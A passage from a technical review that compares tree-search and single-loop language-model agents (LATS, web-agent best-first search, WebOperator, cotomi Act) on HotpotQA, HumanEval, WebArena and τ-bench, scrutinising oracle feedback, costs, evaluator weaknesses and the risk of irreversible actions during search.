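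LATS has some protection against errors like the false "impossible" verdicts in the crosswords because it never discards a node. A node scored too low gets a growing bonus as the search visits its siblings, so the search may return to it before the budget runs out.

Visit counts also have a weakness, according to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026). If the model words the same strategy in two ways, the tree treats them as separate branches with separate counts. Both look unexplored, so the search wastes attempts exploring the same idea twice. The paper replaces the counts with learned estimates that carry over between related branches. This method outperformed strong MCTS methods in tool-assisted mathematics and search tasks.

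### HotpotQA with an answer key

For the HotpotQA comparison, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5, 100 questions and the same three Wikipedia actions as in the original ReAct experiments. The scores again measure exact match.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 | 38% |
| ReAct, best of 250 | 42% |
| Tree of Thoughts over ReAct steps | 39% or 49% |
| Reflexion | 51% |
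| RAP over ReAct steps | 54% |
| LATS | 63% |

Zhou and colleagues write that LATS doubles the performance of ReAct, but this compares a single ReAct attempt with a search that can make 50 attempts and consider five actions at every step. ReAct with 250 attempts is a fairer comparison. LATS still scores 21 percentage points higher, which is too large a gap to be chance even with only 100 questions.

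The paper gives Tree of Thoughts over ReAct steps a score of 39% in the main results and 49% in two later tables on compute use. One of those tables also gives 39% for a search with only 30 attempts, so the lower score may come from using fewer attempts. ReAct scored about 39% with 50 independent attempts, so the tree search added nothing if its score was 39%, but may have helped a little if it was 49%.

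All the methods that made repeated attempts had oracle feedback: the environment immediately returned whether each submitted answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues disclose this. They wanted to measure how well each method uses good feedback, and the Reflexion experiments had used the same set-up.

The 63% is therefore the share of questions on which the search found the right answer at some point, with an answer key stopping it when it did. This is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of an agent that submits one answer. Without the key, an agent would have to use its own evaluator to pick one of its many answers, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often it would pick correctly. The result suggests that LATS is a good way to search when a program can check each result accurately and with little compute, but it does not show that a deployed research assistant would answer twice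 as many questions correctly with LATS.

Exact-match scoring makes the feedback even more valuable. In the original ReAct experiments, 29% of the failures were correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the same share applies here, about 20 of the 68 questions that GPT-3.5 missed with ReAct needed only a rewording. An agent that knows its answer has failed can keep trying other wordings.

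LATS scored 62% without any tools, searching only over chains of thought, which was one point less than with Wikipedia. Tree of Thoughts scored 55% without tools, better than it did with them. Apparently, a model with an oracle can answer many of the questions by guessing from memory and checking each guess. The best result, 71%, came from a version of LATS that started without tools and switched to ReAct steps if that failed. *ReflexGrad* reports 69.5% for its own implementation of LATS on HotpotQA, so the result seems to be reproducible under the same conditions.

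### What each part of LATS contributed

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of LATS one at a time and ran it again on HotpotQA:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full LATS | 63% |
| No reflection | 58% |
| One action per step instead of five | 48% |
| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| No scores from the model | 37% |

Removing the model's scores lowered LATS's performance the most, to 37%. That was no better than 50 independent ReAct attempts, even though LATS still had the oracle, the tree and the reflections. It was also worse than LATS with only one action per step, so branching may not help at all without a way to compare the branches.

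The oracle could not replace the evaluator because its feedback came too late. On HotpotQA an answer is either right or wrong, and a right answer ends the search, so every reward that the program passes back up the tree must be zero. These rewards can steer the search away from failed paths, but only the model's scores can show which unfinished path is the most promising.

LATS used an average of about 173,000 tokens on each question it answered correctly, compared with about 210,000 for Tree of Thoughts over ReAct steps. These averages exclude the questions LATS never solved, and it used its whole budget on each of those. If a failed search uses at least as many tokens as a successful one, LATS used at least 275,000 tokens per correct answer, including failed searches. The paper gives no token count for ReAct, but a ReAct trajectory on HotpotQA has at most seven steps, and most questions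 need no more than four.

### Shopping and programming

LATS gained less on WebShop, where Zhou and colleagues tested 50 shopping requests with GPT-3.5:

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 30 | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 75.9 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model | 67.5 | 45% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

ReAct made successful purchases for 14 of the 50 requests, the best of 30 ReAct attempts for 16, and LATS for 19. Differences this small could be due to chance. (Reflexion's 35% would be 17.5 purchases, so it can't come from a single run on these requests.) The gain in average score, which gives partial credit, is larger and more convincing. LATS seems to have found products that were closer to what the customer wanted but often still wrong in some detail.

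Reflection did not help much here. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's reflections on its failed purchases were often too generic to be useful. The shop scores each purchase against the customer's requirements, and the search can then try again. A real customer would not want an agent to buy up to 30 products to find the right one.

The programming experiments are better evidence for practical use because the agent had no oracle. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests. In LATS, each action is a complete program. The model first writes a few tests of its own, and a program's reward is the share of them it passes. After up to eight rounds of five programs each, LATS submits the program with the highest value, and the hidden tests are run only after that.

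With GPT-3.5, LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, Reflexion 68.1%, ReAct 56.9% and Tree of Thoughts 54.4%. Tree of Thoughts could consider many programs but never received test results, while ReAct did. ReAct also scored slightly higher on MBPP, a larger set of simple Python problems, with 67.0% against 65.8% for Tree of Thoughts. The gap is only four or five problems on each set, too small to conclude that ReAct is better at programming, but searching over programs the agent never ran did no better than following a single line of work with feedback.

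On HumanEval with GPT-4, LATS reached 92.7%, a record at the time, compared with 91.0% for Reflexion and 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Unlike the HotpotQA and WebShop results, the HumanEval results do not include a best-of-k baseline. LATS can write and test up to 40 programs per problem, so it should also have been compared with a model that simply wrote more programs and kept one that passed.

### LATS against simple retries

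Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made that comparison. They ran the published code of several programming agents, including LATS, on HumanEval and recorded how much each one cost. They also built three very simple rivals, which use the example tests that come with each problem:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests.
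- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random and its programs more varied.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

None of them plans, reflects or searches a tree. Kapoor and colleagues ran each method five times on all 164 problems:

| Method | Average solved | Worst and best run | Cost of a run |
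|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% | $9.49 |

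LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. It also did not beat a single attempt by GPT-4. Its results varied more than those of any other method in the table, with nine percentage points between its worst and best runs, compared with two for warming. A more elaborate search can therefore make an agent's results less consistent.

LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by 6.5 points, at a cost of $9.49. A single attempt by GPT-4 cost $1.93 and scored nine points higher than GPT-3.5 with LATS, so in this case a better model was a much better use of money than search.

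Kapoor and colleagues also found errors in the LATS evaluation code, which marked some incorrect programs as correct and left out one of the problems. Zhou and colleagues reported 92.7%, which is higher than the best of the five new runs. The new runs used a later version of GPT-4, but Kapoor and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the version from June 2023.

"AI Agents That Matter" concludes that whether planning, reflection and debugging help with writing code is still an open question. That is fair for HumanEval, but retries work unusually well on that benchmark. GPT-4 solved nine out of ten problems on its first attempt, so it rarely needed a retry, and the program could rely on the example tests to decide when to stop. Tree search can help more when independent attempts keep making the same mistake, as they did on the Game of 24.

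Kapoor and colleagues accept that such methods may be useful on harder programming tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS is expensive and recommend it for difficult tasks or when performance matters more than cost. The two groups disagree mainly about whether HumanEval was difficult enough to justify using LATS.

### Household chores with a newer model

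A later comparison uses neither the answer key nor the example tests. *ReflexGrad* includes results on the household game ALFWorld for Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Each agent had one exemplar and played the usual 134 games.

| Method | Model calls per game | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | about 10 | 65.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts | about 100 | 69.7% |
| LATS | about 140 | 72.7% |
| ReflAct | about 10 | 80.6% |

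LATS's success rate was seven percentage points higher than ReAct's, but it made 14 times as many calls. ReflAct, the single-loop method, changes what the agent writes in its thoughts by having it reflect on its current state and its goal. It beat both kinds of tree search with no more calls than ReAct.

The figures are less comparable than they look. *ReflexGrad* averages ten of its own runs for Tree of Thoughts and LATS, but credits the ReAct and ReflAct figures to Kim and colleagues, whose main comparison covers four other models. It also simplified the search methods. Tree of Thoughts picked the best of three candidate actions at each step, and LATS looked two steps ahead by having the model predict the results of actions, whereas the original LATS carries them out. A full version might do better, though it would have to reset the game each time it went back to an earlier step.

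### Machine-learning tasks with 61 tools

HotpotQA trajectories rarely last more than a few steps. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tested ReAct and LATS on tasks that take 20 or more steps. The benchmark, first released in December 2025, consists of 15 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Using only a fixed set of 61 tools, the agent has to load the data, fill in missing values, convert the columns into a usable form, train a model and save its predictions.

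The agent names every table or model it creates and refers to it by that name later. Each node of the search tree stores only the objects created there, so the program can return to an earlier node without undoing anything. This makes the benchmark a favourable setting for tree search.

Chittepu and colleagues compared ReAct and LATS with three other forms of MCTS that use ordinary code to assign rewards in place of a language model's scores:

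- MCTS-Outcome rewards the agent only when it trains a model or produces a valid file of predictions.
- MCTS-Shaped also gives a reward for each of ten stages, for example when no missing values remain.
- Hierarchical MCTS treats each stage as a separate search and offers the agent only the tools relevant to that stage.

Each method had ten runs per competition. The table shows the median share of runs that produced a valid submission and the median position on the Kaggle leaderboard, where 100 is the top. An invalid run seems to count as zero.

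| Method | Valid, GPT-4o | Position, GPT-4o | Valid, GPT-4.1-mini | Position, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.6 | 30% | 0 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.2 | 20% | 0 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 60% | 7.1 | 10% | 0 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 80% | 9.4 | 70% | 14.4 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 70% | 17.1 | 80% | 16.3 |

LATS did not make either model much more likely to finish the task. With GPT-4o, 99 of 150 LATS runs were valid, compared with 91 for ReAct. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, LATS had 41 valid runs and ReAct had 54. Both differences could be due to chance. LATS did get better positions with GPT-4o, beating ReAct in ten competitions and losing in four. The paper's statement that both methods fail is therefore too harsh on LATS with the stronger model.

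The leaderboard positions are rough because Chittepu and colleagues used samples of the data and their own test sets, as Kaggle keeps the true answers secret. With GPT-4.1-mini, both of their best methods reached position 100 in a competition about the tempo of songs. When they submitted predictions for the same competition to Kaggle, the positions were 5.0 and 0.2. Across the six competitions they checked this way, the general order of the methods stayed the same, but their individual positions changed.

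### When the evaluator misses progress

Chittepu and colleagues blame the poor results of LATS on its evaluator. As a trajectory gets longer, the model must read more messages and tool results before scoring it, and its scores become inconsistent. The search then follows failed branches and abandons good ones.

In one tree-search run on Spaceship Titanic, a competition to predict which passengers on a fictional spaceship vanished, GPT-4.1-mini tried to train a model, but the tool returned an error because some target values were missing. The evaluator scored this state 4 out of 10. The score rose to 5 after the agent removed the incomplete rows, and to 6 after it separated the target from the other columns. The agent then trained a model with about 80% accuracy in cross-validation, but the score stayed at 6. The search moved to other branches, none of which worked, and the run ended without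 a valid submission.

In one successful run, the evaluator gave the agent a 6 just before it trained its model, a 7 just after, and another 7 once it had made its predictions. The evaluator's written comments were often sensible, and correctly listed the remaining steps. But an agent that had nearly finished scored only one point higher than one that had just prepared its data.

The exploration bonus in the selection rule can easily outweigh a difference that small. If the program divides the scores by ten, one point is worth 0.1, while the exploration bonuses in the worked example with children A and B differed by 0.26. The rule is supposed to favour rarely visited branches when the values are uncertain, but when the evaluator gives almost every reasonable state a 6 or a 7, visit counts determine most of the selections.

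Rewards from ordinary code avoided this problem only when they came often enough. MCTS-Outcome, which gave a reward only once a model had been trained, did no better than LATS. In one failed run, its best branch made 18 tool calls without loading the data. Similarly, on HotpotQA, LATS did no better than plain retries when it lacked the model's scores and had only final outcomes to guide it.

MCTS-Shaped and Hierarchical MCTS had other help too. Agents in all three new forms of MCTS received written explanations when a stage failed, for example that some values were still missing, but ReAct and LATS agents did not. Someone also had to work out the ten stages in advance and write a check for each. Hierarchical MCTS depended heavily on showing the model only the right tools at each stage. When GPT-4.1-mini could see all 61 tools throughout, the median share of valid runs fell from 80% to 30%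 on five competitions. Chittepu and colleagues did not test a ReAct agent with the same stages, checks and explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from tree search.

On the same five competitions, 50 runs of LATS cost $75.02 and 50 runs of ReAct cost $7.08. Dividing by the number of valid runs gives the price of each valid submission:

| Method | Total cost | Valid runs out of 50 | Cost per valid run |
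|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | $7.08 | 14 | $0.51 |
| LATS | $75.02 | 11 | $6.82 |
| MCTS-Shaped | $18.59 | 30 | $0.62 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | $22.42 | 34 | $0.66 |

The argument for simple retries also applies here. Ten ReAct runs cost slightly less than one LATS run, and on four of the five competitions at least one of ReAct's ten runs was valid. A program can easily check whether a prediction file has the right format, so a user could keep running ReAct until it produced a valid file. The predictions in that file might still be poor, as ReAct's were in most of these competitions.

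The best method was a single loop in which the agent wrote its own code. This method, ReAct-Code, writes a complete Python program, runs it, reads the errors and revises it up to ten times. In the six competitions for which Chittepu and colleagues submitted results to Kaggle, its median share of valid runs was 90% and its median position was 32.5. The medians were 65% and 20.8 for hierarchical MCTS, the best of the tree searches, and 35% and 0 for ReAct with the fixed tools. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because code gives the agent far more freedom than the 61 tools, and the model may have seen solutions to these competitions in training. They also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, because hundreds of model calls per run would have exceeded their budget of $5,000.

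## Tree search on websites

Tree search has to return to earlier steps, and an ordinary website is much harder to return to an earlier state than the Wikipedia text that LATS worked with. Part of the site's state is in the browser, such as a half-completed form, and part is on a server that the agent cannot see. Before trying a second branch, the agent has to restore the site to how it was before the first, which takes time and is sometimes impossible.

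Researchers have mostly studied tree search on websites using two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a shop's management pages, the code-hosting site GitLab and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site, and these require the agent to understand images. In both, a program checks whether the agent succeeded. People complete about 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks. Because the researchers run the websites, they can reset the sites at any time.

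### Best-first search

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes the first search method to improve agents on these benchmarks. The method uses best-first search, which keeps a queue of pages and always continues from the one with the highest score. Unlike MCTS, it gives no bonus to less-explored branches, so it may never explore a good page with a low score.

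The search looks at most five actions ahead (the depth), tries up to five actions from each page (the branching factor) and judges at most 20 pages (the budget) before it commits to a path. One iteration works like this:

1. The program takes the page with the highest score from the queue and returns the browser to it.
2. GPT-4o judges the page 20 times, based on the task, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the address. Each judgement is worth 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the right track and 0 otherwise. The page's score is the average.
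3. If this is the best score so far, the program records the page as the best one.
4. If the score is high enough or the budget has run out, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page it has found.
5. Otherwise the model suggests a next action 20 times. The program executes the five most common suggestions and adds the resulting pages to the queue.

A new page starts with the score of the page it came from, and the model scores it only when it reaches the front of the queue. Scoring every page immediately would require even more backtracking.

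One task is to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without tree search, the agent added the first can, returned to the homepage and then went wrong. With tree search, it explored other routes after adding the first can, typed a search query and found the correct second can. Suppose 14 of the 20 judgements after the first can is added are "on the right track" and six are "failure". The page then scores 14 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.35, and the tree search continues from there unless another page in the queue has a higher score.

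To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and repeats every action that led to that page. It does not rely on the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

### What search added

The main results compare agents that could take at most five actions, with and without search:

| Benchmark | Agent | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
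| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

The gains on VisualWebArena are too large to be due to chance. Llama's score more than doubled with GPT-4o as the judge, but some of that gain came from using a stronger model's judgments. With LLaVA, a smaller open model, as the judge, Llama reached 13.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which judged its own pages, still improved by about five points.

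Without search, GPT-4o solved 19.8% of the VisualWebArena tasks when it could take 30 actions, barely more than when it could take five, so allowing more actions would not have replaced the search.

Koh and colleagues then varied the evaluator on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 judgements | 30.0% |
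| GPT-4o, 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own checker | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 judgements instead of using a single one added 8.5 points, about twice the gain from search with a single judgement. Many of GPT-4o's errors here seem to be random, unlike its repeated rejection of "agend" in the crosswords. The benchmark's checker always identifies success correctly but gives no credit for partial progress, so search might exceed 43.5% with an evaluator that also recognised progress perfectly.

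Most of the benefit came from looking one action ahead. With five candidates and a depth of one, the agent solved 32.0% of the same 200 tasks, compared with 37.0% at a depth of five. Comparing the immediate results of several clicks may therefore matter more than exploring long branches.

Search also did better than sampling whole trajectories and using the same evaluator to pick one, an approach that levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they compared tree search with re-ranking on database queries. One possible reason for the difference is that a website responds to every click, so the evaluator can score a partial solution by what it has achieved so far.

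### Time and cost

A budget of 20 pages can require up to 20 times as many model calls as acting without search. The resets add to the delay. *VisualTreeSearch* (2025), a system for visualizing these searches, reports cutting the time for one reset from 50 seconds to 2, which reduces the total for 20 resets from almost 17 minutes to 40 seconds. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025), another tree-search agent, cut execution time by up to 40.4% compared with earlier methods, partly by remembering which actions it had already tried on a page.

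Faster resets help only on a site the researchers control, because an online shop will not restore its database to let a customer's agent try another link.

Koh and colleagues also acknowledge that five actions are too few for some tasks, since the hardest ones usually take a person ten or more. They expect larger searches to do better, but those would take longer. Their evaluator relies heavily on screenshots, so it would need changes for work such as programming, where the results of running the code matter more.

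### A better agent without tree search

The same paper lists AgentOccam, an agent that solved 43.1% of the WebArena tasks without tree search, more than twice the 19.2% that GPT-4o solved with search. AgentOccam mainly improved the input that the model receives about each page.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the two ideas, because AgentOccam used GPT-4-Turbo and could take many more actions than Koh and colleagues' agent, which stopped after five. Still, search raised GPT-4o's WebArena score by only 4.2 points, while AgentOccam scored 28 points above GPT-4o's score without search. In 2024, someone with limited time to improve a web agent should probably have improved the model's input before adding tree search.

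Koh and colleagues reply that the two approaches could be combined. That is possible in principle, but search can correct fewer mistakes if the agent makes fewer.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Tree search tests an action by carrying it out. In Koh and colleagues' method, the program executes all five candidate actions from a page before the evaluator scores any of the results. If one of them is "Place order", the program places the order before the evaluator can give it a low score. The shop will still charge the customer even if the search then abandons that branch.

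Replaying actions on a live site can duplicate their effects. Suppose the route to a promising page includes posting a comment. On a test site, the reset deletes the comment before the program posts it again. A live site has no reset, so returning to the page twice could leave three copies of the comment.

Irreversible actions also disrupt the search itself. After the agent deletes an item, the pages in its queue may no longer match the site. It might return to a page to edit the item and find it gone.

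An agent in a single loop can also order the wrong product, but it takes the action that currently seems best, while a tree search is designed to try alternatives and abandon most of them.

Koh and colleagues recommend keeping destructive actions out of the search, with either hand-written rules or a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive. But an agent cannot avoid such actions altogether, because many tasks require it to buy something or send a message.

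Another option is to predict the results of actions before taking them, as in RAP. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes WebDreamer, which does this for websites and executes only the action it selects. This avoids trying every button, but inaccurate predictions can lead to a bad choice.

### How WebOperator limits the damage

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to make search with real actions safer by scoring candidate actions before executing them. A language model turns the task into a checklist, then estimates how much each action would help complete it. The agent keeps untried actions in a queue, so it can reject a bad one without testing it on the website.

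The program also treats actions differently depending on what they change. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only the page's temporary state. Submitting a form can change persistent state, such as the shop's database, and Dihan and colleagues call such actions destructive even when the user wants them.

Before an action, the program uses simple rules to guess whether it is destructive:

- Clicking a link, scrolling or switching tabs counts as safe.
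- Clicking a button counts as potentially destructive, unless its label suggests otherwise ("back", "search", "refresh") or it only opens a pop-up.
- Pressing Enter after filling in a field counts as potentially destructive, because it may submit a form.
- Everything counts as safe if the user is not logged in.

The last rule is risky outside a benchmark. Many shops let guests place orders, and anyone can send a message through a contact form.

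After the action, the program checks the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally just retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive by this test. False alarms mostly make the agent put off harmless actions. Failing to flag a destructive action is more serious, because the later check comes too late to prevent the change.

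The agent generally tries safe actions before destructive ones. After taking a destructive action, it marks all earlier pages as invalid, never tries to return to them, and starts a new tree from the current page.

For ordinary backtracking, the program opens the nearest checkpoint in a new tab and repeats only the actions needed from there. A checkpoint is a page that has its own address and stays the same after a refresh. Before each action, the program compares the page with a stored copy to check that the relevant button or field still exists and that its surroundings have not changed. If something doesn't match, the program closes the tab and the agent stays where it was. If everything matches, the new tab replaces the old one.

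These precautions protect the search more than the user. WebOperator does not ask for permission before a destructive action, so a confident agent can still buy the wrong thing. On a site whose content changes constantly, every attempt to backtrack may fail, which leaves the agent limited to a single sequence of actions.

### WebOperator's results

WebOperator solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps. It solved 48.4% with 15 steps, 42.7% with 10 and 24.4% with 5. Earlier tree-search agents with GPT-4o had reached 35.8% (*Branch-and-Browse*) and 37.2% (a method based on Monte Carlo tree search).

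The agents had different step budgets, although Dihan and colleagues describe these conditions as identical. The two earlier agents had ten steps for each part of a task, while WebOperator had a fixed number for the whole task, which makes its 42.7% with ten steps more impressive. But WebOperator could also look up examples of successful actions in a database that other researchers had collected on the same WebArena sites, so its lead does not come from search alone.

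To find out what helped, Dihan and colleagues started with a ReAct agent and added one part at a time, testing each version on 155 WebArena tasks. The table leaves out some of the intermediate versions:

| Version | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| + only offers and accepts valid actions | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| + several varied candidates | 54.8% | 25.3 |
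| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| + destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| + better rules for choosing actions | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| + backtracking in a separate tab | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Plain tree search lowered the score from 54.8% (85 tasks) to 51.6% (80 tasks). The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that tree search by itself helped a fairly good agent. The score rose again only after the program had better rules for choosing the next action, such as when to accept that the task is finished.

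A much simpler change helped almost as much as the search. The program blocked impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, and reported the problem so that the ReAct agent could choose again. This solved nine more tasks and slightly reduced the number of actions the agent generated. Adding everything else solved another ten tasks but more than tripled the number of actions. With only 155 tasks, even the gain of ten could be due to chance.

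WebOperator backtracked to an earlier page at least once in about 40% of the WebArena tasks it solved, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. It might have solved some of these tasks without backtracking, since an agent can often recover by going forward, for example by searching again.

One failure on the forum shows why backtracking needs informative feedback. The agent filled in the address field of a new post, then the title and the text, and submitted it. The site returned only "500 Internal Server Error". The address had caused the error, but the agent could not tell which of its steps to change, so it kept trying the same thing.

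WebOperator also did well on live websites, completing 63.6% of 129 tasks from another benchmark, WebVoyager, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam. Most of these tasks involve looking something up on sites such as an online dictionary or the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, so they are a poor test of how safely the agent handles purchases or messages.

### WebArena in 2026

Tree-search agents no longer have a clear lead on WebArena. These are some of the highest scores, with WebOperator included for comparison:

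| Agent | Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act, full version | Single loop, votes on actions, can split tasks | 75.7% |
| cotomi Act, basic version | Single loop | 74.4% |
| WebTactix | Tree search in parallel tabs | 74.3% |
| OpAgent | Several cooperating agents | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single loop | 68.0% |
| WebOperator | Tree search | 54.6% |

WebTactix ranks first on a list kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for agents, but the list leaves out cotomi Act and Claude Opus 4.6. WebTactix's score of 74.3% excludes 13 tasks that had no valid result. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score to 73.2%.

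The project page for *WebTactix* describes a search that opens several browser tabs, tries a different plan in each and records the results in a shared tree. This saves time, but it does not solve the reversibility problem, because an order placed in one tab also affects any other tab that uses the same account.

*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the Japanese company NEC that works in a ReAct-style loop. In the full version, the model suggests up to five actions at each step and the program executes the most common one. Like self-consistency, this uses several samples without an evaluator, and the agent never has to undo the actions it did not choose. The full version can also split a task among several copies of the agent. Together, these two additions raised the score by only 1.3 points.

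Better descriptions of the page made a larger difference. In a separate test with Gemma-4-31B, an open model, the agent solved 40.6% of 82 tasks when it received a full text description of each page. It solved 53.3% when the program also described what had just changed, such as a "Submit" button appearing. This is the same lesson as AgentOccam's result two years earlier. A web agent often fails because it doesn't notice what its last action did, and fixing that doesn't require exploring other branches.

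On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, the full version of cotomi Act solved 80.4% and people solved 78.2%. That is a difference of four tasks, so the agent did about as well as the people.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reports an average score of 68.0% over five runs, using one model with general instructions. If an oracle had picked the best of the five runs for each task, the score would have been 74.0%. Most of the tasks Claude failed in a typical run were therefore tasks it failed in all five, so simply retrying has limited room to improve the score.

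These scores are hard to compare because the agents use different models. WebTactix runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and beat Claude Opus 4.6 by six points, so its search may well be useful. But without a score for DeepSeek-V3.2 in a comparable single loop, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the search. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly attributes OpAgent's 71.6% to both the model and the software around it.

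The scoring differs too. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's automatic checker made a significant number of mistakes, so three people checked every result by hand. Anthropic replaced one of the models used for grading and rewrote its instructions. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) notes that a correct answer can be marked wrong because of its format, and that an agent can reach the right state and then spoil it by continuing to act. A difference of a point or two between leading agents is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

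Single loops remain the usual design. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes existing web agents as largely based on ReAct. General-purpose coding agents also lead on *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and more varied benchmark. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 62.3% of tasks, with up to 50 steps per task.

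## Running the same task many times

Most of the scores so far are averages over single attempts. Even Anthropic's report of five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on WebArena doesn't include how many tasks the model completed all five times. That number matters because a customer whose refund fails isn't helped by the fact that another attempt would have worked.

τ-bench (June 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Shunyu Yao, who led the ReAct and Tree of Thoughts papers, developed the test with colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents.

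### How τ-bench checks an agent

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives written rules and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome is correct. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

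When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one and looks for the required information in the agent's messages. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. The check is fast and needs no model as a judge, but it misses some violations. An agent that files the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules and still passes.

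### From one run to eight

Yao and colleagues compared 12 models. The best, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0, which makes its choice of tokens as predictable as possible, while the simulated customer's wording varied. pass^8 therefore mostly measures whether the agent can handle eight versions of the same conversation.

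The drop is steep, but it would be much steeper if GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every task. Its pass^8 would then be 0.612^8, or about 2%. That is the minimum for a 61.2% average, because pass^k is never less than the average success rate raised to the power k. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

Yao and colleagues read 36 of the agent's failed conversations in the shop. In just over half, the agent put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter it made the wrong decision under the rules, and in the rest it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange several items, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged only the first item, which made it impossible to exchange the second, even with a retry.

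### ReAct without exemplars

Those results come from function calling, the built-in format that developers train a model to use for tools. Yao and colleagues also tested two plain-text formats without examples in the prompt: ReAct, and ReAct with the thoughts removed. On the shop tasks, function calling beat both text formats when used with the strongest models, and ReAct did better than the version without thoughts. Adding a "think" tool to the function-calling agent did not help.

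For the airline, Yao and colleagues list GPT-4o's scores on their code page:

| Method | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Actions only | 36.5% | 21.7% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| ReAct | 32.5% | 23.3% | 18.5% | 16.0% |

ReAct did worse than actions alone on average, but better when the agent had to succeed on every run of a task, for two or more runs. Thoughts may have made the agent more consistent, but at pass^4 ReAct solved eight tasks and actions alone solved seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The table is better evidence that the ranking of two methods can depend on how many times they have to succeed.

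Yao and colleagues tested neither Reflexion nor tree search. They considered Reflexion unrealistic because an agent has only one chance to serve a customer, and they thought planning methods such as Tree of Thoughts might be too slow for a live conversation.

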